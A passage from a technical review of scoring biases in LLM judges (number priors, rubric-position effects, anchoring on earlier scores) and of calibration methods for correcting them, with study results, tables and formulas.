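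Scores can change without becoming less accurate. Qwen3-8B changed almost half of its scores when the rubric ran from 5 to 1, but its Spearman correlation with human ratings rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. Qwen3-32B changed 52% of its MT-Bench scores when the scale used Roman numerals, and its agreement with GPT-4.1's reference scores also rose.

Li and colleagues recommend unconventional but orderly rubrics, such as descending order or letter grades, and advise against random order. Yet random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BiGGen Bench among these formats, 0.595 compared with 0.567 for the standard rubric. Letter grades raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation on all four datasets but lowered Qwen3-8B's. Because the differences are this small and the runs were not repeated, a developer would have to test the format on their own judge.

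Renaming the scores doesn't remove token biases. Models are also biased toward some letters. Llama-30B, for example, favored A in multiple-choice questions, and A is also the usual top grade. Roman numerals can share a first token, as 1 and 10 do, because i, ii, iii and iv all begin with the same letter.

### Position in the rubric

When a rubric gives each score its own line, scoring resembles a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour a line because of its position. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* by scoring each text with ten versions of a five-point rubric. They rotated the orders 1-2-3-4-5 and 5-4-3-2-1 through all five starting points, so each score appears twice in each position. Even a judge that always gives a 4 will pick each position 20% of the time, so any departure from 20% must come from position.

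The table shows how often six judges picked the first and last lines on SummEval. The last two columns give the increase in Pearson correlation with human ratings from averaging scores across the ten orders instead of across ten runs with one fixed order. HANNA is a collection of stories with human ratings.

| Judge model | First line | Last line | Gain on HANNA | Gain on SummEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
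| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | -0.009 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.076 | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | -0.004 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.070 | 0.027 |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first line and Gemma-3-27B the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a related effect in survey answers. Reversing the response options moved a small model's normalised average answers by about 0.20, and the model favoured later options.

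Xu and colleagues separate position from the score itself with a model of the judge's choice:

$$u_{i\ell s}=\gamma_{i\ell}+\beta_\ell+\alpha_s$$

Here $u$ is how strongly the judge prefers score $\ell$ in place $s$ when it judges text $i$. The term $\gamma$ represents the content, $\beta$ a general preference for a score, and $\alpha$ a preference for a place. The standard deviation of $\alpha$ across the five places was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B, enough to double the odds that the judge picks a given line, and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. Both a number prior and leniency would be part of $\beta$, because each number keeps its description when the lines move.

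#### How many orders are enough

Averaging the ten balanced orders gave a clearly higher correlation than ten runs with a fixed order in eight of the 12 cases, and never a clearly lower one. Ten random orders did about as well, so exact balance is unnecessary. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%.

Repeating a single order ten times captured only 8%. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that two runs in the same direction usually work as well as a mixture. The likely reason is that Xu and colleagues' judges ran at temperature 0 and gave almost identical answers each time, so averaging removed little noise and created few fractional scores. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting position bias. Ten fixed-order runs at a higher temperature would be a fairer control.

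The gains are also only loosely related to the strength of the bias. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest preference for certain positions, with a standard deviation of 0.52, but gained nothing on HANNA. Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.076, though its preference was half as strong.

Changing the order can matter more when a developer picks the best of several responses. The top response out of four differed between the fixed and balanced orders for 15% to 41% of prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the order of the rubric. Many of the changes may instead come from broken ties or small random differences, since GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with almost no position bias, also changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

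Instructions reduced the judge's position preference less than permutation did. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced it by 1%, and step-by-step checking reduced it by 8%. Rewriting the list as continuous prose increased the preference by 21%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, lowered it by about a third.

#### Several criteria in one prompt

A similar bias appears when a judge scores several criteria at once. Xu and colleagues changed the order of the criteria and found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. With Qwen3.5-9B, moving one SummEval criterion changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Permuting the lines for each score doesn't correct this bias, so the criteria also need to be put in random order or scored in separate prompts.

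### Scores shown in the prompt

A judge's prompt may also contain scores given to other texts or earlier drafts. These can act as anchors, numbers that pull later estimates towards themselves. In an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

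Anchoring differs from a number prior because its effect depends on the number shown. A judge with a prior for 4 favours 4 even when the prompt contains no score. But the two may be strongest under similar conditions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models resist anchors when confident, even if wrong, and remain susceptible when unsure. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six open models and found that anchors mostly shifted output probabilities in the expected direction, by amounts that varied greatly between models.

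#### Reference answers with scores

Li and colleagues began their study after they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant, and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. To test the effect, they gave their judges reference answers with a score from 1 to 5 attached. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores similar to the reference's.

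Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 changed between 35% and 46% of the BiGGen Bench scores. It also produced some of the highest correlations with human ratings, without pulling scores towards its own the way the other references did. The experiment can't show whether the other references pulled scores because of their numbers, since each one also illustrates what a response at that level looks like. Attaching different scores to the same reference answer would separate the effect of the number from that of the answer.

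#### Earlier scores

In many systems, a judge scores a draft, a model revises it, and the judge scores it again with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of that old score with 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a valid score. Eight judges scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 with three different prompts. The first had no history, the second called the text a revision, and the third added an attempt number and an earlier score. This earlier score was chosen at random from below 4, the threshold for acceptance, regardless of the text.

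The third prompt lowered the average score from all eight judges compared with no history, and for seven of them the 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero. The drop ranged from 0.009 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.706 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The large number of evaluations makes the averages for these texts precise, but 20 texts are a small basis for predicting the effect on others.

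A judge could reasonably infer that a text rejected once is probably weak, which could explain the fall without anchoring. Testing high earlier scores and irrelevant numbers would help to rule this out, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested neither.

Their closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on whether the value of the earlier score matters. On one creative-writing task, the history moved nearly all the probability from "5" to "4", whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. (The judge could give decimals, so "4" covers every score from 4.0 to 4.9.) On one summary, however, the new score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score, as anchoring predicts.

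Prompt instructions didn't solve the problem on that summary. Without them, the history lowered the score by 0.43 points. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis, the drop grew to 0.63. When it warned the model to disregard earlier scores, the size of those scores stopped mattering, but the score still fell by 0.46.

Earlier verdicts can have the same effect even when they contain no numbers. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 marketing messages that another model had put in the wrong compliance category. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong one. On 219 other messages, showing a wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning removed this difference, with accuracy at 74.4% whether or not the label was shown. Because the same warning failed on the numerical scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues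 recommend leaving irrelevant earlier judgements out of the prompt.

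## Removing the number prior from the probabilities

A researcher who has a good estimate of the number prior can remove it by dividing the judge's probabilities by the estimate and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Most of the methods in this section are versions of one formula:

$$p'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\left(\frac{g(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the estimated prior, and the target $g(y)$ is the distribution an unbiased judge would produce in the same measurement. The strength $\lambda$ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the full correction. The formula adds $\lambda\,[\log g(y)-\log\pi(y)]$ to the logit of each score $y$.

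The middling text from the discussion of rewards had an expected score of 3.00, which a fourfold preference for 4 raised to 3.47. If the estimated preference is exactly fourfold and the target is uniform, the full correction divides the weight of 4 by four and restores 3.00. At half strength, the correction divides the weight by two and gives 3.23. The methods differ mainly in where they get the estimate.

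### Temperature

Raising the temperature needs no estimate at all. It replaces each probability with

$$p_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)^{1/T}$$

Raising the temperature weakens both the prior and the evidence. At temperature 2, a 4 to 1 preference for a number becomes 2 to 1, and evidence of 9 to 1 drops to 3 to 1. Temperature doesn't change which score is most probable, so it has no effect on the mode score.

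Sato and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on English–German translations and English grammar corrections. Higher temperatures lowered the kurtosis of the scores, especially for the judges whose scores clustered most. The correlation with human scores peaked at each model's default temperature, which was 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three judges.

A wider spread of scores can be just noise. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses from three widely separated levels, five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the rank correlation between the average scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88. Because the levels were so far apart, the test would not have shown any loss of finer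 distinctions.

Sometimes a lower temperature works better. JudgeMoE, by Liu and colleagues, combines the score distributions of six judges. They tried temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 for the combined distribution, and 0.7 did best on their validation data.

### An empty input

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced contextual calibration for classification with GPT-2 and GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews and then "N/A" in place of a third. The model should have had no opinion, but it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The method treats such answers as the prior:

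1. Replace the text in the prompt with "N/A" and read the probabilities of the permitted answers.
2. Do the same with an empty string and with the symbol that some models use for a missing word, and average the three results to get $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$.
3. For each real text, divide the probability of every answer by $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$.

For a judge that reports an expected score, the results then have to add up to 1:

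$$p_{\text{CC}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)/p_{\text{cf}}(y)}{\sum_k p(k\mid x)/p_{\text{cf}}(k)}$$

The original paper's formula also applies a softmax to the divided values. This doesn't change which value is largest, which is all Zhao and colleagues use, but it would distort an expected score. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the prior is even, removing the prior should leave the probabilities unchanged, but the softmax would turn 0.9 into 0.83.

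The method needs no human scores and raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The gain depended on the choice of empty input. On film reviews, GPT-3's accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man." On news topics, accuracy rose from 48.5% to between 57.3% and 66.5%, depending on the input.

#### When an empty text deserves a score

An empty input such as "N/A" is less neutral for a judge than for a classifier. Under the HelpSteer2 rubric, a response that fails to address the user's request scores 0, so a sound judge should give "N/A" a 0. Suppose it does so with 90% probability and splits the rest equally among the other four scores. Contextual calibration would treat this correct judgement as a bias and divide the odds of a 0 against any other score by 36, for every response.

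In tasks that compare two texts, replacing both with "N/A" can give a misleading estimate of the model's prior. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested calibration methods on a dataset that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With "N/A" in both places, the model favoured yes, apparently because the two strings match. Correcting for this made its answers to real questions worse. Similarly, two copies of "N/A" would deserve the highest score in a sentence-similarity task.

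Random words don't reliably solve this. Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that averages over 20 random sequences of words from the task's own texts, and it failed on the same dataset. A model that judges coherence has good reason to give such a sequence a low score. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* adds that nobody had verified that "N/A" is free of content for a language model, whose training text will rarely have included it as an input.

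Many judge prompts also contain a source article or a user's request. The researcher can blank out that text too, which moves the prompt further from normal use, or keep it and measure a new prior for each article or request.

### The average over real texts

Zhou and colleagues avoid artificial inputs. Their batch calibration takes the judge's average distribution over the $M$ texts in a batch as the prior:

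$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x_i)$$

The method averages the model's probabilities over a batch of texts, then divides each text's probabilities by this average. It needs no human labels or extra model runs, and if texts arrive over time, a running average can replace the batch average. Over 13 classification tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models, it had the highest average accuracy of the calibration methods compared.

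The uniform target is a serious problem for quality scores because the average contains the base rate as well as the number prior, and dividing by it removes both. Suppose an unbiased judge's average distribution is 30% on 3 and 70% on 4 because most of the texts are good. For a text with $P(3)=0.4$ and $P(4)=0.6$, the division gives 0.61 and 0.39. This lowers the expected score from 3.60 to 3.39 and the mode score from 4 to 3.

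A uniform target is safe when the researcher controls the base rate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning with Human Judgement* that this is the case when a judge compares two texts in random order, because each position should then win equally often. A uniform target would also be safe for a test set in which every score is deserved equally often, but few sets of human ratings are so evenly distributed.

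### Matching the human distribution

Distribution calibration uses the human base rate as its target and multiplies the judge's probabilities by $q(y)/p(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the human distribution of scores and $p(y)$ is the judge's average distribution. The formula is correct if the judge and people differ only in how often they use each score, so that texts the judge gives a 4 look like texts people give a 4. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* writes this condition as $p(x\mid y)=q(x\mid y)$.

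That study found good evidence for the condition in a simple case. When GPT2-XL classified film reviews, it ranked a random positive review above a random negative one more than 95% of the time on average, but its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, barely reached 0.8. The model put the reviews in nearly the right order but set the threshold between positive and negative in the wrong place, which reweighting can fix. The researchers also tried estimating $q(y)$ instead of assuming it was uniform, but their estimates were so unstable that the results were worse than with no correction.

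Sato and colleagues adapted the method to judges whose probabilities are hidden:

1. Draw ten scores for the text and discard any invalid ones.
2. Estimate $p(y)$ from 1,000 sampled scores.
3. Fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over a limited range, to human scores from other data. The area under the curve for each score is $q(y)$.
4. Average the text's sampled scores with the weights $w_i$:

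$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{q(y_i)/p(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}q(y_j)/p(y_j)}$$

The correction reduced clustering much more reliably than it improved accuracy:

| Task | Judge model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English–German translation | Gemma-7B | 128.17 | 47.93 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| | Mistral-7B | 52.92 | 3.39 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
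| | Llama-3-8B | 21.05 | 11.89 | 0.347 | 0.380 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 4.21 | 2.70 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| English grammar correction | Gemma-7B | 1.03 | 2.09 | 0.428 | 0.430 |
| | Mistral-7B | 8.49 | 0.11 | 0.250 | 0.297 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 3.51 | 0.99 | 0.180 | 0.021 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 2.20 | 8.16 | 0.369 | 0.353 |

Kurtosis fell in six of the eight cases. Correlation with human scores rose in four, but two of those gains were only 0.002. On grammar, Llama's kurtosis fell by more than two thirds and its correlation fell almost to zero. Sato and colleagues conclude that calibration helps judges that are already fairly accurate and tends to harm the others. The translation results fit this pattern better than the grammar results, where Mistral improved despite a low start.

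#### Why rare scores add noise

Part of the damage may come from combining large weights with only ten samples. Suppose a judge gives an 8 to 90% of texts and a 7 to 5%, while people give each of these scores to 20%. Before rescaling, an 8 then has a weight of 0.22 and a 7 has a weight of 4, so a single 7 counts as much as eighteen 8s. A text with nine 8s and one 7 gets a calibrated score of 7.33 instead of 7.9, while a text with ten 8s stays at 8.

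The difference can be due to chance alone. If a text has a 10% chance of a 7 on every draw, ten draws contain no 7 about 35% of the time and exactly one 7 about 39% of the time, so the same text would often score either 8 or 7.33. Reading the probabilities directly, where possible, avoids this noise.

#### Different standards

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested whether replacing the judge's prior with the human one brings its scores closer to human scores. They used the coherence ratings in HANNA and SummEval, and estimated both priors by averaging over the data. The mean absolute error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on HANNA but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval.

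They conclude that judges and people disagree mainly because their standards differ, so the condition behind the formula fails. The SummEval result supports this. But on HANNA, the correction removed 28% of the error, so how often the judge used each score mattered there.

The average score alone is a poor test of any correction that uses human scores. In one experiment in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), all four corrections brought the judge's average to within 0.08 points of the human average of 3.78. The paper points out that a program that gave every text a 3.78 would have come even closer.

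### Random numbers as the prior

Asato and colleagues get the prior from requests for random numbers, using the averaging procedure described in the section on favoured numbers. A uniform target is natural here, because every permitted number should be equally likely if the request really is for a random one. The method has four steps:

1. Measure $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ with ten paraphrases of the request. In one version, the scoring task's instructions come before the request.
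2. Calculate the correction $B(y)=\log U(y)-\log P_{\text{random}}(y)$, where $U$ is the uniform distribution.
3. Choose the strength $\lambda$ from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, using texts with human scores.
4. Add the correction to the judge's logits and take the expected score:

$$\tilde P(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}\bigl(\ell(y)+\lambda B(y)\bigr),\qquad \hat y=\sum_y y\,\tilde P(y\mid x)$$

The term $\log U(y)$ is the same for every score, so it cancels in the softmax. The method divides the judge's probabilities by $P_{\text{random}}(y)^{\lambda}$.

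Very small values of $P_{\text{random}}$ can make the correction huge. Asato and colleagues set a minimum of $10^{-12}$. On a five-point scale, a score at this minimum gets an extra 26 logits at full strength, which would make it the top score for almost every text. Even at the lowest strength of 0.1, its odds against a score with a random-number probability of 0.2 rise about 13-fold. Such small values are more likely at the study's temperature of 0.2. If they measured the prior at that temperature and the logits at temperature 1, a strength of 0.2 would be roughly a full correction.

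#### Results on four tasks

The tests covered the helpfulness of chatbot responses (HelpSteer2), the coherence of summaries (SummEval), the similarity of two sentences (STS-B) and how closely two sentences are related in meaning (SemRel2024). The table shows average Spearman correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100. The averages without Llama come from the study's results for the individual judges.

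| Task | Judges | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness | All five | 13.0 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| | Without Llama | 13.0 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| Coherence | All five | 34.4 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| | Without Llama | 39.6 | 43.0 | 36.8 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
| Similarity | All five | 61.9 | 68.1 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
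| | Without Llama | 75.5 | 77.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 77.6 |
| Relatedness | All five | 56.3 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| | Without Llama | 63.7 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 67.8 |

With all five judges, random-number debiasing with the task instructions did best on coherence and similarity, and contextual calibration did best on helpfulness and relatedness. The largest gain was on similarity, where the correlation rose from 61.9 to 71.5, mostly because Llama's rose from 7.5 to 47.0. Before correction, Llama's scores were typically off by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, so it was barely doing the task. Even after correction, Llama was less accurate than any of the other judges were before it.

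Without Llama, the two methods are nearly tied on coherence, similarity and relatedness, and contextual calibration is 3 points ahead on helpfulness. The theoretical problems with the empty input therefore had little visible effect on these results. Contextual calibration is also simpler, since it has no strength parameter to tune.

The effect of the task instructions is harder to assess. Adding them raised the five judges' average score on every task except helpfulness. On similarity, though, only Llama benefited, and the other four judges did as well or slightly better without them.

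Distribution calibration lowered the average rank correlation on all four tasks, by between 0.3 and 2.2 points. But it also brought the judges' score probabilities closer to the human scores on every task, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Sato and colleagues' results, too, the scores look more like human scores but often rank the texts no better.

Both random-number versions improved squared error more consistently than rank correlation. With the task instructions, average squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02 on coherence and from 3.01 to 1.57 on similarity. Removing a shared prior should have this effect, because the prior distorts the size of scores more than their order.

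All five judges had at most 14 billion parameters and gave a score without reasoning first. Asato and colleagues list larger models and written reasoning as future work. The correction will probably have less effect after reasoning, because the judge is usually almost certain of its score by then. If it assigns 99.9% probability to a 4 and 0.1% to a 3, even a fourfold correction in favour of 3 lowers the expected score by only 0.003.

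#### Why the method fails on HelpSteer2

On HelpSteer2, four of the five judges overused 3, so a useful correction would have made 3 less likely. But the models seldom chose 3 as a random number, so the method made it even more likely. The corrected scores were about as inaccurate as the original ones.

The middling text shows the effect in numbers, with 4 as the overused score. Suppose the random-number test finds 4 only half as likely as the other scores. At full strength, the correction doubles the weight of 4 when it should have divided it by four:

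| | $P(2)$ | $P(3)$ | $P(4)$ | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evidence alone | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| With the fourfold preference for 4 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 3.47 |
| After the mistaken correction | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 3.68 |

Tuning the strength on human-scored texts limits the damage but can't prevent it, because the lowest permitted value is 0.1, which still raises the expected score slightly, to 3.50. Adding 0 to the permitted values would let the researcher switch the correction off. Adding negative values would help detect the problem, because if a negative strength works best, that is a sign that the random-number test points in the wrong direction.

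Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited ability of the models. The correlations support this, because even the best uncorrected judge reached only 0.21 on helpfulness. But a judge could also overuse 3 for reasons that a random-number test can't detect. It may prefer 3 only when it is grading, or it may apply the rubric more strictly than the human raters. Strictness isn't a number prior, so we shouldn't expect removing number priors to correct it.

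Before applying the correction, a researcher can check whether the judge uses any score more often than people do but gives it a low probability in the random-number test. If so, the correction will make the overuse worse. This check requires human scores, which are also needed to tune the correction's strength.

#### Choosing the strength

Asato and colleagues repeated the experiment with strengths of up to 10. A wider range cannot worsen the result on the texts used for tuning, but results on the test texts were mixed. Without the task instructions, the average rank correlation rose from 65.0 to 70.6 on similarity and from 58.1 to 62.3 on relatedness. On coherence, it fell from 35.0 to 31.9 without the instructions and from 38.0 to 31.4 with them.

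The worst case was Qwen2.5-14B on coherence with the task instructions, where the correlation fell from 49.0 to 30.0. With 320 texts for tuning, chance alone would rarely cause such a large drop. The chosen strength may have suited a different measure, such as squared error, at the expense of the ranking.

A strength above 1 is also hard to justify if $P_{\text{random}}$ is an accurate estimate of the prior. At a strength of 2, the method replaces a preference with an equally strong one in the opposite direction. If a strength above 1 works well, the random-number test has probably underestimated the prior, or the correction is compensating for something else.

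Using all 100 paraphrases of the random-number request instead of ten barely changed most results, but it raised Llama's correlation on similarity from 14.2 to 23.1.

Asato and colleagues suggest choosing a separate strength for each text, using 0 for texts the judge already scores correctly. This requires a way to recognise those texts without human scores, which they leave to future work.

### Subtracting a smaller model

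Fujinuma found that models from one family favour similar numbers, and used this for a correction called contrastive decoding. A main judge and a smaller assistant from the same family read the same prompt. The method then picks the token with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_{\text{asst}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the main judge gives 2 a probability of 0.5 and 4 a probability of 0.4, while the assistant gives them 0.9 and 0.01. With $\lambda=0.1$, the subtraction multiplies the odds of 4 against 2 by $90^{0.1}$, or about 1.57, which changes the score from 2 to 4.

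Unlike the other estimates, this one changes with every text, so it contains the assistant's judgement as well as its number prior. If both models have the same prior, the corrected distribution is

$$p'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{e_{\text{main}}(y)}{e_{\text{asst}}(y)^{\lambda}}\;\text{prior}(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

where $e$ is the distribution that each model's evidence alone would give. A $\lambda$ of 1 removes the prior completely, but it also penalises every score for which the assistant has good evidence. If the two models judged equally well, nothing would be left. The ideal assistant therefore has the same number bias as the main judge and no ability to judge.

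Qwen2.5-3B, which rarely produced a readable score, came close to this ideal. Its correlations with human coherence ratings were between -0.06 and 0.03. It still worked as an assistant because the method only needs its token probabilities.

#### Results by score range

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of coherence on SummEval:

| Main judge | Assistant | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | Average |
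|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 | 0.392 |
| | 3B | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.426 | 0.398 | 0.438 |
| | 7B | 0.444 | 0.282 | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.385 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 | 0.330 |
| | 3B | 0.332 | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 | 0.344 |
| | 1B | 0.363 | 0.390 | 0.337 | 0.408 | 0.375 |
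| | 3B | 0.357 | 0.315 | 0.305 | 0.419 | 0.349 |

These values are from Fujinuma's tables. The paper's text gives a rise from 0.330 to 0.352 for Llama, but the tables list those averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

For Qwen2.5-14B, the 3-billion-parameter assistant raised the average correlation from 0.392 to 0.438, with the largest gain on 2–6. It made almost no difference on 0–4 and 1–5, where the judge already did well. With either assistant, Llama's correlations rose on 1–5 and 2–6 and fell slightly on the other two ranges. Most of the falls are within the margins of error. A developer who can choose the range gains little from using the method with Qwen2.5-14B, since the judge alone reaches 0.468 on 1–5 and the best corrected result is 0.470.

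With the 7-billion-parameter assistant, Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation fell below its uncorrected level. Nearly all of the loss was on the 1–5 range, where the correlation dropped from 0.468 to 0.282. Fujinuma attributes this to a larger assistant penalising correct scores, which is consistent with the formula above. But the same assistant raised the correlation on 2–6 and 3–7, so a badly chosen setting for 1–5 could also be responsible.

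The results for other qualities were mixed. Qwen2.5-14B's average with the 3-billion-parameter assistant rose from 0.438 to 0.464 on relevance and from 0.310 to 0.370 on consistency. On BiGGen Bench, where shifting the range had hardly affected the judge, the average rose only from 0.500 to 0.517. Qwen2.5-7B's average on relevance fell from 0.371 to 0.299.

#### Tuning two settings

The method has two settings to tune, $\lambda$ and a temperature for the assistant. (The paper's formula for this temperature lacks the exponential function, so the temperature would cancel out as printed.) Fujinuma tried 24 combinations for each pair of models, range and quality, using 10 of the 100 articles in SummEval. Even with 16 summaries per article, this is a small sample for so many choices.

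For Qwen2.5-7B's relevance scores on the 2–6 scale, the search selected the highest strength available, $\lambda=1$, and the correlation on the remaining articles fell from 0.398 to 0.134. The selected strength was 0.1 or lower for most other combinations, so a developer who can't tune carefully would be safer with a small value.

Fujinuma compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, but not with the expected score, which also usually beats the greedy score and needs no second model or tuning. It is therefore unclear how much contrastive decoding would improve a judge that already uses expected scores.

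### Costs and access

Running the correction is cheap for most of the methods, and human scores are often the larger expense:

| Method | Source of the prior | Extra model runs | Use of human scores | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | None | None | To choose the temperature | No |
| Contextual calibration | Empty inputs | Three per prompt | None | Yes |
| Batch calibration | Average over the texts being judged | None | None | Yes |
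| Distribution calibration (Sato and colleagues' version) | 1,000 sampled scores | Ten samples per text | To fit the target | No |
| Random-number debiasing | Requests for random numbers | Ten per range, or per task and range | To choose the strength | Yes |
| Contrastive decoding | A smaller model from the same family | One small-model run per text | To choose two settings | Yes, from both models |

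Asato and colleagues used between 208 and 1,500 human-scored texts to choose the strength for each task. Of these methods, only contrastive decoding has to run a second model on every text. Fujinuma notes that this adds no overhead if the developer already uses speculative decoding, which uses a small model to draft a large model's output and so speeds it up. The two models also need the same score tokens, which limits the choice of assistant model.

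When a provider hides token probabilities, contrastive decoding is impossible. A researcher can still measure a random-number prior by counting sampled answers, as Coronado-Blázquez did, but using it to correct scores requires each text's score distribution, which must also come from samples. Reweighting can't restore a score that is missing from those samples, and a score with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time.

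These corrections can be made on short scales even when an interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, since the two differ only by a constant. Scores missing from the 20 tokens are a greater risk here than when computing an ordinary expected score, because dividing an arbitrary floor value by a small prior can produce a sizeable probability. On scales that include 10, the correction has to apply to the probability of the whole score, or a change meant for 1 will also affect 10.

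When the probabilities are unavailable, the remaining options are to sample at a suitable temperature, calibrate the distribution from samples, or change the prompt, such as by using a different score range or averaging over the standard and reversed scales.

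## Learning a correction from human scores

A researcher with enough human-scored texts can correct a judge's scores without first estimating its number prior. They can fine-tune the judge until its expected scores match the human scores, or leave the judge unchanged and train a small model to predict the human scores from the judge's score probabilities. Both methods need a human score for every training text, while distribution calibration needs only the overall distribution of human scores.

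None of the studies in this section measured the number prior before or after training. They report how well the final scores agree with the labels. That agreement can improve because the prior has weakened, because the judge has become better at the task, or because it has learned how often each score occurs in the training data.

### Expected Value Alignment

Ji and colleagues trained a judge for Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The judge rates a proposed reasoning step on its logic, its fit with the current state of the proof, and its clarity. Experts critiqued such steps and gave each a decimal score from 1.0 to 5.0. The data, about 1,800 training records and 400 test records, included deliberately flawed steps that cite invented theorems.

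The training method, Expected Value Alignment (EVA), works as follows:

1. Round each expert score to a whole number and place it after the critique in the training text. Keep the decimal score separately.
2. At each score position, calculate the expected score $E$ from the logits of the five tokens "1" to "5".
3. Compare $E$ with the decimal score $R$ for each of the three qualities, and add the average squared error to the usual language-model loss:

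$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+0.5\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(E_k-R_k)^2$$

The first term trains the model to reproduce the critique and the rounded scores. The second preserves differences that rounding removes.

#### How the loss acts on a number prior

The effect of the squared error on the logit of a score $y$ follows from its derivative:

$$\frac{\partial (E-R)^2}{\partial \ell(y)}=2\,(E-R)\,p(y)\,(y-E)$$

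If the expected score is too high, training lowers the logits of the scores above it and raises the logits of the scores below it. If the expected score is too low, training does the opposite.

In the discussion of rewards, a fourfold preference for 4 moved the good text's expected score from 4.30 to 4.16 and the middling text's from 3.00 to 3.47. If the labels are 4.30 and 3.00, the middling text's expected score is now too high, and lowering the logit of 4 reduces it because 4 is above 3.47. The good text's expected score is too low, and lowering the same logit raises it because 4 is below 4.16. Training on either label therefore lowers the logit of 4, which is the right correction.

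The squared error has little effect on a judge that is nearly certain. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 99.9% to 4 and 0.1% to 3, but the label is 3. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the logit of 3 is then only about -0.002, compared with almost -1 for the language-model loss, before weighting. Judges that write a critique first are often this certain, so the language-model loss may account for much of the correction.

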